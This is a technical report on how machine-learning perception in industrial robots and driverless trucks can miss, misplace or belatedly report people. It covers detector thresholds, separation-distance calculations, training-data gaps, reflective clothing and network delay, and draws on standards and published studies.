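# Collisions between people and machines controlled by machine learning: bad data, missed detections and protective measures

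## How a learning-based machine senses people and decides to move

Industrial robots are programmable mechanical arms, and driverless industrial trucks carry goods through factories and warehouses. For a long time, most of these machines worked behind fences or in marked lanes, repeating movements that an engineer had set in advance. Manufacturers now equip many of them with machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such software can detect a person in a camera image or plan a route through a busy hall, but it also makes safety depend on information. If the software fails to detect a worker, or receives the worker's image half a second late, the machine can hit them even when its motors and brakes work perfectly.

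*Safety of machinery* (2021), technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 from the International Organization for Standardization, gives a good short account of what machine learning changes. In several of its examples, learning makes the machine no more dangerous. One is a weed sprayer that uses cameras to tell crops from weeds and opens individual nozzles. A cab protects the driver whether or not the sprayer uses machine learning. Another is a laser cutter that tries different ways of pushing finished parts out of a metal sheet, using 180 pins and more than 2,500 suction cups, and shares the methods that work with other machines. Guards keep people away from the cutting table, so what the cutter learns hardly affects their safety.

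Without AI, a driverless truck travels at a set speed on predetermined routes that are mostly separated from their surroundings, so a designer can work out beforehand where people and the truck will meet and put barriers there. With AI, software calculates a route and speed to suit the overall flow of goods. The route may lead through a work area, where people turn up at random places.

ISO compares the conventional truck with the learning truck using the headings of ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery. An assessment under that standard starts with the limits of the machine's use, its space and the life of its parts. All three are looser for the learning truck. Its movements vary within a boundary, nobody can say in advance how people and the truck will meet there, and the wear on its brakes is only partly predictable. The hazard is the same for both trucks,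 a collision that crushes or shears, but the risk can be higher with the learning truck because it may go faster, accelerate harder, change direction suddenly or enter a place without enough clearance. Guards protect people from the conventional truck, while for the learning truck ISO relies on sensors that detect bystanders and then slow, stop or reroute it, or on a speed limit low enough that contact does no harm.

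ISO concludes that the ISO 12100 method can "completely" address the risks that AI brings to machinery, provided that the AI acts within limits the manufacturer has specified. But its report excludes machines whose AI can act beyond those limits with unpredictable effects, and safety systems that themselves use AI, such as safety-related sensors.

That second exclusion limits the report's conclusion more than it first appears to. Without barriers, the truck's safety depends on sensors that detect people, and the report does not cover sensors that use a learned model to do this. Its conclusion applies to a truck whose learned software picks the route while a conventional laser scanner stops it in front of people, but not to a truck that relies on a learned camera detector to see them.

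ISO still lists the 2021 report as current, but other documents have begun to fill the gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC TR 5469), covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that monitor AI-controlled equipment. ISO 12100 itself is under revision. According to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), an Italian trade site's copy of the opening pages, the draft that went to a twelve-week ballot on 20 July 2026 adds machine learning, cyber threats and data corruption to the standard's scope. It also adds a reference to AI whose behaviour evolves by itself.

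Three terms recur throughout this report. The draft defines a *safety function* as a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk, such as stopping when a person comes near. Choosing the shortest route to the loading dock is not a safety function. Standards specify the required reliability of a safety function as a Performance Level. A *safe state* is the condition, usually standstill, that the machine enters when it cannot rely on its information. An *operator* is anyone whose work brings them within reach of the machine, not only the person at a control panel. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the robot installation standard ISO 10218-2:2025, requires protection for operators during commissioning, maintenance and repair too. Here the term also includes colleagues who only walk past on the site.

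### From sensor to brakes

After a person steps into an aisle, several devices and programs operate in sequence before the truck stops. Each works only with what the previous one passed on, and each takes time.

**Sensor.** Cameras record images, lidar measures distances with laser light, and radar measures them with radio waves. All three deliver data in separate frames, so no new data arrives between frames. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells from Operator Occupancy*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) used a depth camera that takes 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026) tracked hands ten times a second, or once every 100 milliseconds. They identify this rate as the limit on their robot's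 ability to avoid people.

**Network.** A cable or radio link carries the frames to a computer, which may be in the machine or elsewhere in the building. A frame that waits in a queue along the way becomes *stale data*, an accurate record of people's earlier positions that is too old to show where they are now.

The **detector** is the learned model that marks people and objects in the frame. A common type proposes many candidate boxes, rectangles that might contain something, and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. The program then discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold, which an engineer chooses. If the threshold is 0.7, the program discards the box around a half-hidden worker who scores 0.6, which is a *missed detection*. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 keeps that box but may also keep one around a coat on a hook, a *false detection* that stops the truck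 unnecessarily.

Several boxes usually remain around each person after the threshold, because neighbouring candidates have all detected the same body. *Non-maximum suppression* removes the duplicates. The program keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the best remaining box until none is left to check. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

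Suppose two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and one is 20 pixels to the side of the other. They share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their overlap is 0.67. If the limit is 0.5, the program deletes the weaker box. This is correct if both boxes show the same person, but if the weaker box shows a colleague standing just behind that person, the program has deleted a correct detection. If the colleague's box is 60 pixels to the side, the overlap falls to 0.25 and the program keeps both boxes. Some newer detectors learn to produce one box per object and skip this step.

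Some systems locate points on the body instead of drawing boxes. Zhang and colleagues locate 21 points on each hand. Bajrami and colleagues use a model that finds up to 18 body points per person. They read the distance of each point from the depth image and project the resulting skeleton onto the floor plan to get the person's position. They take a valid value from neighbouring pixels where the depth reading is invalid, at edges or on reflective surfaces.

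**Tracker.** A detector processes each frame separately. The tracker links detections of the same person across frames and estimates that person's direction and speed. Bajrami and colleagues match skeletons by how closely their body points agree, then smooth the points to remove jitter. Many trackers also extrapolate a person's position for a few frames after the detector stops detecting them. This can bridge a brief gap in detection, but only for someone the detector has already found.

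The planner works out where the machine should go and how fast. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (Tonola, Faroni and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a robot arm. One program computes a path before the arm moves. A second revises the path at least five times a second during the motion, favouring paths on which the nearby person will slow the arm least. The revisions are meant to improve efficiency, and in tests the gain over standard approaches reached 60%. Five revisions a second would give little protection against a collision, since a person walking briskly covers 0.32 m between revisions. A separate module handles safety by capping the arm's speed according to the person's distance.

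The controller turns the permitted speed into commands for the motors and brakes. In the production cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the robot runs at full speed while the outer warning field is empty and stops once someone enters the inner protective field. In between, its speed rises in proportion to the person's distance from the inner boundary, so a person halfway across the warning field halves the speed. Bajrami and colleagues point out that a safety assessor can follow such a rule during acceptance testing. After a stop command, the brakes need time to engage and more time to stop the machine.

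The effect of a perception error depends heavily on whether the learned detector is part of the chain that stops the machine. In the cells of Bajrami and colleagues, a laser scanner stops the machine, and the camera only collects statistics on where people stand. Software uses these to propose a better size for the protective field, and a safety engineer reviews the proposal before anything changes. A perception error can therefore make the proposal worse without making the cell less safe. The two participating companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise. *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a neural network processes the camera image and feeds the controller of a robot arm, including its emergency braking, so a perception error directly affects the arm.

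### Four ways for the information to fail

In a *wrong detection*, the detector misses a person, reports one who isn't there, or puts a real person in the wrong place. Its output is false but arrives on time and in the proper format, and everything that uses it may be working correctly.

Adigun and colleagues looked for cases like this in a simulator, with a virtual worker and a robot arm at a conveyor belt. Their program varied the conditions and steered each new trial towards less distance between worker and arm. In one of the unsafe cases it found, only the belt speed had changed, from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second, and the simulation ended in a breach of the safety zone around the arm. A simulation is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a factory, but this one shows that a condition seemingly unrelated to the vision system can determine whether the arm keeps its distance.

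In a *network fault*, the sensor records the person correctly but the data arrive late, damaged or not at all. A complete loss of data is easier to handle because a watchdog, a timer that monitors a regular signal, can stop the machine when the signal doesn't arrive. A simple timer will not detect that each item is half a second old if the data keep arriving at the normal rate.

*Lack of computing resources* has a similar effect. The frame reaches the computer on time, but the detector has to wait for a processor that is busy with other work, or takes longer than usual because the scene is crowded. The result may be correct but arrive too late to be useful.

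An *attack* can imitate any of these faults. Somebody may alter what the camera sees, forge messages on the network or flood the computer with work. Accidental faults occur whether or not anyone is near the machine, and most of the time nobody is, but an attacker can wait until someone is close.

### The protective separation distance

How much lateness or error a machine can tolerate depends on how much room it has kept. The *protective separation distance* is the smallest distance at which the machine can still stop before it touches an approaching person. The standard formula adds up six parts:

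Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- **Sh** is the distance that the person covers from the moment they become detectable until the machine stands still. It equals the person's speed multiplied by the sum of reaction time and braking time.
- **Sr** is the distance that the machine covers during the reaction time, before it begins to brake.
- **Ss** is the distance that the machine covers while braking.
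- **C** is the intrusion distance, an allowance for how far a part of the body can reach into the sensed area before the sensor responds.
- **Zd** is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- **Zr** is the uncertainty in the machine's own position.

*Reaction time* is the time from when a person enters the sensed area to when braking starts, so it includes every delay in between. For a laser scanner, Bajrami and colleagues count the scanner's response time, one cycle of the control computer and the time the brakes take to engage. A learned detector adds delays from the frame interval, the network and the model's computation.

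ISO set out this method, called speed and separation monitoring, in the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The method is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, which gives the calculation in a separate annex. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new texts and found that moving the formulas into the standard made them binding. The standard also requires the company that installs the robot to state response times and stopping distances in the instruction handbook, so a buyer can in principle check the calculation.

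Zhang and colleagues apply the formula to a small robot arm at a table. Assuming a hand speed of 0.8 m/s, an arm speed of 0.3 m/s, a controller reaction time of 0.08 s and a stopping time of 0.15 s, they calculate a required distance of about 35 cm. Their robot avoids hands using simulated springs, which push the arm away harder as a hand comes nearer. In tests with the basic setting, the smallest distance averaged 21.8 cm, and the arm spent an average of 4.6 seconds closer than 35 cm in runs of a little over a minute. With stronger and longer-reaching springs, that time fell to half a second and the smallest distance rose to 30 cm, still short of the requirement. Pushing the arm away from people evidently does not guarantee a minimum distance, although each setting had only five trials and the laboratory controller had no safety-rated stop.

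The 0.08 s reaction time is the controller's alone, and new hand positions arrived only every 0.1 s. Adding one of these intervals to the reaction time increases the required distance by 0.11 m, which is nearly a quarter of the new total of about 0.46 m.

### A truck and a walking person

The same formula can describe the driverless truck, although it was not developed for that purpose. ISO's robot standard does not cover the mobility of robots on driverless trucks, and the trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4.

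Let a person walk towards the truck at 1.6 m/s, the worst-case walking speed that Bajrami and colleagues take from the standard ISO 13855. The truck approaches at 1.5 m/s. Its reaction time is 0.1 s, and it brakes at 3 m/s², which takes 0.5 s. The intrusion distance C is 0.1 m and the two uncertainties together make another 0.1 m. Then:

- Sh = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.96 m
- Sr = 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m
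- Ss = ½ × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 m
- C + Zd + Zr = 0.2 m

The total is 1.685 m. More than half of that is the distance the person walks, since the formula assumes that they notice nothing and keep going until the truck has stopped. A faster truck needs much more distance, because its braking distance grows with the square of its speed and the person has more time to walk while it stops. At 3 m/s the truck would need 3.76 m, more than twice as much.

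Each further 100 milliseconds of delay adds 0.31 m, because in that time the person covers 0.16 m and the truck, still at full speed, covers 0.15 m.

A delay that the designer knows about costs productivity. The machine can keep a larger distance or drive more slowly, and Tonola and colleagues give the formula for the second option. If S is the present distance, a the deceleration, Tr the reaction time and vh the person's speed, the highest safe speed is

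v = √(vh² + (a·Tr)² − 2a(C − S)) − a·Tr − vh

where C stands for all the allowances together, here 0.2 m. At a distance of 1.685 m the formula returns exactly the truck's 1.5 m/s. At 1 m it permits 0.83 m/s, and at 0.36 m the truck has to stand still. If the reaction time rises from 0.1 to 0.2 s and the designer has allowed for it, the truck may do 1.24 m/s at 1.685 m. It loses some time on each trip and nobody is in more danger than before.

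If the delay goes unnoticed, the truck continues at 1.5 m/s and still allows only 1.685 m, although it now needs 1.995 m. The table shows both cases for a person who becomes detectable at 1.685 m and keeps walking. The last column generously assumes that the full 0.2 m of allowances is available as spare room.

| Extra delay | Distance needed at 1.5 m/s | Safe speed at 1.685 m, if the delay is known | Truck's speed on contact, if it is not |
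|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.685 m | 1.50 m/s | no contact |
| 100 ms | 1.995 m | 1.24 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| 200 ms | 2.305 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.65 m/s |
| 300 ms | 2.615 m | 0.79 m/s | 1.03 m/s |
| 400 ms | 2.925 m | 0.60 m/s | 1.37 m/s |
| 500 ms | 3.235 m | 0.44 m/s | 1.50 m/s |

The allowances absorb about 65 milliseconds. Beyond that, the truck is still moving when it reaches the person, and from about 440 milliseconds it hits them before the brakes begin to act. The truck's records may look normal up to the collision, because every frame contained the person and every speed command was consistent with the distance the software was using.

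Companies also have reason to trim these allowances. A large protective field lets the robot run fast, but people who don't work at the cell keep walking into the field, and each intrusion causes a stop and a restart. Bajrami and colleagues proposed cutting the safety distance of one cell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, about 17%, and measured an average productivity gain of 9% across the two cells they equipped. The smaller field still met the separation requirement for the reaction time used in the calculation, but it leaves less margin for any delay the calculation omits.

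### When the detector reports nobody

All of this assumes that the machine has detected the person. The safety module compares the required distance with a measured one, and if the detector has reported nobody, there is no measured distance to compare. The truck may then drive at whatever speed the planner sets. None of the six terms covers this case, including the uncertainty Zd, which describes how far off the position of a detected person may be.

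A brief miss has the same effect as a delay. At ten frames a second, each frame in which the detector misses an approaching person adds 100 milliseconds to the reaction time and 0.31 m to the separation distance needed. At 30 frames a second, each missed frame adds about 0.10 m. Five consecutive misses at the slower rate correspond to the last line of the table. If the detector never finds the person, because of their posture or the lighting, for example, the truck never reacts to them, so no separation distance is long enough and better brakes would not help.

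Older protective devices, such as light curtains, let a machine run only while they receive a signal. A light curtain sends beams across an opening to a row of receivers, and the machine stops if an arm breaks a beam, a lamp fails or a lens gets dirty. With a camera and a learned detector, the machine normally proceeds when the list of detected people is empty. The list is empty when nobody is in the aisle, but also when the detector has missed a person standing there.

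## When the detector misses or misidentifies a person

The detector can miss or misidentify a person even when the sensors, network and computer all work. It learned what people look like from labelled examples, and a worker who looks different from the people in those examples may score below the confidence threshold.

### What the machine does after each kind of error

A missed person is absent from the list of detections, so the truck keeps its speed. A person labelled as an object is on the list, and the truck follows the rule a programmer wrote for that kind of object. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (Shih, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives a set of such rules for a factory transport robot, which has cameras mounted low to watch the strip of floor beside it, where its main sensors often miss small things. The robot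 stops for a hand, a foot or a fallen operator. It drives over tools and materials smaller than 50 mm, such as bolts, tape or paper. The rules list gloves twice, once among the small tools that the robot may run over and once among the safety gear for which it must stop or find another way. If the detector labels a gloved hand as a glove, whether the robot stops depends on which rule applies.

Shih and colleagues also tested a simpler device that avoids this problem. It projects a laser line onto the floor and gives a warning whenever anything interrupts the line. It detected every medium-sized and large object, including body parts, and missed only very thin ones such as rubber bands and zip ties. But it also gives a warning for every dropped washer, so they wanted a detector that can tell objects apart.

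Mislabelling can matter even when the machine avoids everything in its way. Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, a doctoral thesis about a large driverless orchard vehicle, points out that a vehicle can keep a wider zone around people or pass them more slowly only if it recognises them as people. If it labels a worker as a post, it gives the worker only as much clearance as a post, and it may also plan its path as if the worker will stay still.

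If the detector finds the person but overestimates their distance, the machine slows down too late. For example, if every distance reading on the truck from the previous section is one metre too long, the formula uses 2.685 m when the person is 1.685 m away. It then permits 2.29 m/s, although the highest safe speed is 1.5 m/s. At the moment of contact, the formula uses 1 m and still permits 0.83 m/s.

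Software that relies on a single camera is prone to overestimating a person's distance because the camera records no depth. If it calculates distance from a person's apparent height, it will place a worker 4 m away at 8 m when the worker crouches to half their standing height. Some software instead uses the point where the feet meet the floor. If a pallet hides the feet, the lowest visible part of the body is higher in the image, where more distant floor appears, so the software again overestimates the distance.

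Position errors can hide a hazard even when the detector has found everyone. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026) describes software that warns when people are under crane loads. In one failure, a wrongly drawn box put the bottom of the load close to nearby workers, so the program no longer recognized that the load was hanging. In another, the program raised a false alarm because a worker and a load overlapped in the flat image, although one was well behind the other. The software missed about 15% of the video clips that human reviewers had marked as unsafe.

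The fourth error is flicker, where the detector finds a person in some frames and loses them in others. Trackers usually ignore a detection until a later one confirms it, because many isolated detections are false. Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026), in *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, used two trackers that report a person only after at least two matching detections and drop a track after more than three frames without a match. If a detector running at ten frames a second found a worker in every fifth frame, it would detect the worker twice a second. But each detection would start a provisional track that the tracker would delete after four frames without a match, just before the next detection, so it would never report the worker or predict where the worker is going.

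Even when the detector does not flicker, waiting for a second detection takes time. Jayawickrama and colleagues tested their trackers on clips with three frames a second, so confirmation took at least a third of a second. That delay would add 1.03 m to the separation distance for the truck in the previous section. A designer can let the truck brake on the first detection and use the tracker only for planning, but then every isolated false detection stops the truck.

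A better tracker does little to reduce flicker. Jayawickrama and colleagues scored tracking on a scale where 1 is perfect and each missed person, false detection or swapped identity lowers the score. Their two trackers scored 0.83 and 0.81 with the detector that worked best for tracking, and 0.38 and 0.52 with a weaker detector.

### Hidden legs, low postures and poor light

The largest of these studies of why detectors miss people, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), tested eight detectors on street images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The data included which of 17 body points were visible on each pedestrian, so the researchers could compare the miss rates for people with and without, say, a hidden ankle.

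Missed detections rose most when a person's legs were hidden. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector ALFNet missed people with a hidden ankle about 31 percentage points more often than people whose ankle was visible. For a hidden nose, the difference was about 4 points. Part of the ankle effect must come from other body parts hidden at the same time, since whatever covers an ankle often covers the knee too. The result is still a concern for warehouses, where pallets, low shelves and conveyors hide people from the feet up.

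The detectors were also worse at finding people with their legs together than people in mid-stride, and worse at finding people seen from the side than from the front or back. People with their legs together are usually standing still, as they do when picking goods from a shelf. People seen from the side are usually crossing the vehicle's path.

Street images contain few examples of the postures that worry safety engineers most, such as a mechanic lying under a conveyor. Bell describes an older lidar method for farm vehicles that worked for upright people, but doubts whether it would detect someone who had fallen or was tying a shoelace. That method used hand-written rules, but a learned detector has the same weakness if nobody in its training images is kneeling or lying down.

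A lidar takes fewer measurements of a person who is farther away. Bell's lidar scanned in 16 layers, all of which could land on a person 1.7 m tall at close range, but only five did at 10 m. The person who labelled the training data reported being nearly certain when recognising people at 1 m, but having almost no certainty at 10 m unless they could follow the movement over several frames. The detector therefore learns from doubtful labels at long range. A lidar with more layers extends the distance at which people can be recognised.

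Glare, water on the lens and leaves in front of it also interfered with Bell's cameras in the orchards. Dust lowers the contrast of a camera image and can produce lidar points where there is nothing solid. For robot arms, *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) suggests searching in simulation for the light levels at which the software stops recognising the operator, but reports no measurements.

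For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring organisation AAA drove four recent car models at 40 km/h towards a walking dummy, five times each by day and five times each at night with low beams. The cars avoided the dummy in 18 of 20 runs by day and 12 of 20 at night. Performance in the dark has improved, since the 2019 versions of the same four models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs.

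### The confidence threshold

Engineers describe a detector's errors with two numbers. *Recall* is the share of the people present that it reports, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are real people. A higher confidence threshold usually improves precision at the cost of recall. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured the share of pedestrians missed at four thresholds:

| Detector | No threshold | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
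|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

The same threshold produces different miss rates in different models. At 0.5, Cascade R-CNN misses one pedestrian in twelve and ALFNet nearly one in two. A company that installs a new model and keeps the old threshold may change the miss rate severalfold without noticing. The choice of model also matters a lot. In the table, Cascade R-CNN at its strictest setting misses fewer people than CSP or MGAN with no threshold.

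No factory could use the threshold in the first column, even though it looks attractive for safety, because the program would keep even its least certain guesses. At ten frames a second, a truck processes 288,000 frames in an eight-hour shift. A false detection in one frame out of a thousand could stop it up to 288 times. People who have to restart a truck that often will ask for a higher threshold.

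Requiring two or three detections in a row before the machine stops prevents many false stops but adds some delay. How well this works depends on whether errors are independent from frame to frame, and often they are not. If a detector misses a person in 10% of frames at random, the chance that it misses them in five given frames in a row is about 1 in 100,000. But a worker crouching behind a pallet is hard to detect for the same reason in every frame, so the detector may miss them for as long as they stay there. Similarly, a detector can mistake a coat on a hook for a person all day.

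Precision alone is a poor measure of safety. PV-RCNN, one of the detectors in the crane study, produced no false detections of people but missed 76% of the people present. Bell faced a less extreme trade-off between two networks for detecting people in lidar data. One missed 77 people and produced 101 false detections, while the other missed 126 and produced 11. Bell preferred the first because it missed fewer people. Also, 94% of its false detections came from a rubbish bin of a kind absent from the training data, a problem that is easier to fix than a missed person.

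### High test scores and unfamiliar sites

Jayawickrama and colleagues measured how much a change of viewpoint costs. They mounted a lidar on an overhead crane, 2.94 m above the floor, and looked for people below. The detectors had learned from driving data, in which the sensor sits on a car and people appear from the side. The researchers first ran some of them unchanged. Then they retrained five detectors on just 29 labelled scans showing three people, and tested them on 76 scans showing ten other people. This table gives the share of people found by the two best, counting everyone within the stated horizontal distance:

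| Distance | SECOND, retrained | VoxelNeXt, retrained | SECOND, unchanged | VoxelNeXt, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 m | 83% | 97% | 29% | 48% |
| up to 2 m | 89% | 98% | 46% | 59% |
| up to 3 m | 88% | 87% | 57% | 52% |
| up to 4 m | 85% | 74% | 52% | 43% |
| up to 5 m | 85% | 73% | 52% | 43% |

Two further detectors found nobody before retraining. Retraining with just 29 scans greatly improved the results, which is good news for anyone who installs such a system, because labelling 29 scans is a small job. The retrained detectors still miss too many people for a safety function. Each row includes the people in the rows above it, so VoxelNeXt's fall from 87% to 74% means it found fewer than 74% of the people between 3 and 4 m away. All the scans came from one workspace, with nobody farther away than 4.5 m, so the retrained figures don't show how well these detectors would work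 in another hall.

The test was also lenient about position, counting a detection as correct if the reported box and the true box overlapped by at least 0.10. Two boxes of the size used in the study, 0.8 by 0.6 m, still pass when one is shifted 65 cm to the side. SECOND's correct detections overlapped the true boxes by 0.535 on average, which corresponds to a shift of about 24 cm if the boxes differ only in position. That shift alone would exceed the 20 cm of allowances in the truck example.

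A model can do well on test images and then fail in the field, as happened with Bell's orchard vehicle. Bell trained a network to sort camera images into three groups: someone in the vehicle's path, people present but outside the path, and nobody present. The training set had 16,364 images from several orchards, taken in different seasons and at different times of day. The network classified 99.4% of 8,180 test images correctly. It did poorly in the field, where it recognised people outside the path only twice in 300 images.

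Bell suspected that these people were too small in the image, or that the training images didn't capture the conditions of the field test. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so they had the same gaps. If some of them were also near-copies of training images, as happens with frames from one recording, the score would be higher still. The thesis dates from 2019 and newer networks are much better, but a modern network tested this way could get an equally misleading score.

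Adding local images can introduce a new error. Bell trained another detector on 510 street photographs with pedestrians, and in the orchard it mistook kiwifruit trunks for people. Bell then added 510 orchard images without people to the training data. The false detections on trunks disappeared, but the detector now missed many real people. Bell suggests it may have learned that orchards contain no people, because none of the orchard images it was trained on showed anyone. The same could happen in a factory that records its training images at the weekend, when nobody is working.

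The near-perfect result of Shih and colleagues calls for even more caution. No suitable photographs of the floor beside a robot existed, so they cut about 2,800 pictures of 70 items out of their backgrounds and pasted them onto images of factory floors. They used 3,500 of the resulting 5,000 artificial scenes for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The detector reached a mean average precision of 100%, a measure that summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half.

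Since the test scenes came from the same pool of cut-outs and floors, the score shows only that the detector can find familiar objects in new arrangements. It doesn't cover a boot that the researchers never photographed, or a hand that reaches in from the edge of the image, casts a shadow and is half covered by a sleeve. The published results by class cover bolts, nuts, washers, connectors, wires, screwdrivers, wrenches, markers, zip ties and Allen keys, but not hands and feet, which are the reason for the robot to stop. For real camera images, Shih and colleagues show examples, including a correctly detected foot, but give no miss rate.

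Even for the tools, the same table lists recall between 82% and 92%. A detector that is perfect over all thresholds should find everything at a well-chosen one, so these figures were probably measured at a stricter threshold or on other images. Shih and colleagues do not explain the difference. A robot has to run at one threshold, so the recall at that setting would be more useful to a buyer than the 100% figure.

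### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

On many work sites, people wear reflective clothing so that drivers notice them. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, reported that such clothing can make automatic braking systems less likely to notice them. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk at night. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

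The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs overall. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 runs, while the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 hit it in 84% and 88% of theirs. The table gives the average reduction in speed with low beams, using figures from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). An average below 100% means the car hit the dummy at least once.

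| Car and street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The clearest evidence comes from the Mazda, which braked for the dummy in plain black at every light level but never braked when the dummy wore the strips. The Honda didn't react to any clothing on an unlit road, so its tests could show harm from reflective material only under street lighting. The jacket, however, helped the Mazda in the dark. Kidd and Spivey suggest that strips on black clothing may break the human outline into separate pieces, but they could not inspect the software to check.

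Each figure is based on a few runs, because the researchers made at most three per condition from each side of the road and could stop after two without a response. They also put the strips on black cloth, whereas road workers wear them on bright orange or yellow. The researchers say that such clothing might not interfere with the braking system.

AAA's tests partly fill that gap, because in some runs the dummy wore a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, of the class that American road workers use. This clothing did not worsen the results in daylight. At night, the Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in every run with either outfit. The Tesla Model 3 avoided it in four of five runs with ordinary clothing and all five with high-visibility clothing, while the Chevrolet Malibu improved from one run to three. The Honda Accord braked in three of five runs with ordinary clothing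 and avoided the dummy in two. With high-visibility clothing, it gave no warning and did not brake in any run.

The four cars together avoided the dummy in 13 of 20 night runs with the work clothing and 12 of 20 with ordinary clothing, so the Honda Accord's failure doesn't show in the total. With only five runs for each kind of clothing, the Accord's result could be due to chance. If the clothing made no difference, all three of its responses would still fall among the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve. But IIHS had already found a Honda that stopped responding to reflective material, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

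Reflective vests are still worth wearing because human drivers, including forklift drivers, notice them. Kidd, quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems cant see people* (2025), wants governments to keep recommending reflective material.

The failure rates of these cars are a poor guide to failure rates in factories. The cars were travelling at 40 km/h on dark roads, several times faster than a truck in a lit hall, and their brakes back up a driver who is supposed to be watching. Many industrial trucks also carry a laser scanner that stops them for any obstacle, including a person in any clothing. But in factories too, a change of clothes can probably make a learned camera detector miss a person it would otherwise find. Few pedestrians wear reflective strips, but everyone on a work site may wear the same vest, so a detector with this weakness could miss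 the whole workforce. The employer knows which vest it is and can test the machine with it, both in the dark and by day, and again when the supplier changes.

The same reflective strips can make people easier to find with a different sensor. Bell's lidar recorded its highest intensity values only for reflective material, and a short hand-written program that used no machine learning searched for those values. It found everyone in a vest within 4 m and raised no false alarms in more than 20,000 frames from an orchard. The vehicle needed at most 1.4 m to stop. Detection became less reliable beyond about 3.6 m, where a strip can fall between two laser beams. The program also can't find a visitor without a vest, or a worker whose strips are hidden behind a crate.

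## When the network delays, loses or corrupts data

Even a detector that finds everyone cannot prevent a collision if its results reach the truck too late. On many sites the results have to cross a network, because the camera, the detector and the brakes are in different places.

One reason for separating them is that a fixed camera can detect a worker hidden from the truck by a corner. In *Enhancing Indoor Mobility with Connected Sensor Nodes*, Ning, Cui and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind for hospitals, in which cameras and lidars in the building track pedestrians and send lists of their positions to a central computer that serves robotic beds and delivery robots. A server that plans routes for a whole fleet also needs data from every truck. Another reason is that remote computers can be more powerful. According to *FogROS2* (2022), mobility, power and price limit the computers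 that robots can carry, and planning how a robot grasps an object took 1.2 seconds using a cloud data centre, down from 14. An edge server, a powerful computer in or near the building, gives a similar benefit over a shorter route.

*Overload-Robust Latency in 5G-TSN* (2026) reports that wired Ethernet still carries almost all time-critical factory traffic. But a truck can't trail a cable, and even around a fixed robot arm, people can get caught in cables, which also make a work cell slow to rearrange. Takács, Hajós and colleagues (2026) therefore removed them in *Removing Infrastructure Barriers in Human-Robot Collaboration Through Wireless Reconfigurable Cells*. The camera on their robot arm sends its images over 5G, the mobile phone standard, which a factory can also run as a private network. A computer elsewhere stops or slows the arm when it detects a hand.

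### How each fault misplaces a person

Suppose the truck from the earlier examples receives a worker's position from a ceiling camera 50 times a second. The worker walks towards the truck at 1.6 m/s, so they cover 3.2 cm between messages.

With a steady *delay* of 200 milliseconds, the truck's software places the worker 32 cm farther away than they are. Ning and colleagues simulated such delays with recordings of nine pedestrians. When they raised the delay from 50 to 150 milliseconds, the share of people the system located correctly fell from 91% to 72%, and the average position error grew from 22 to 27 cm. The recordings were the same each time, but at the longer delay many positions were too old to match where the people were.

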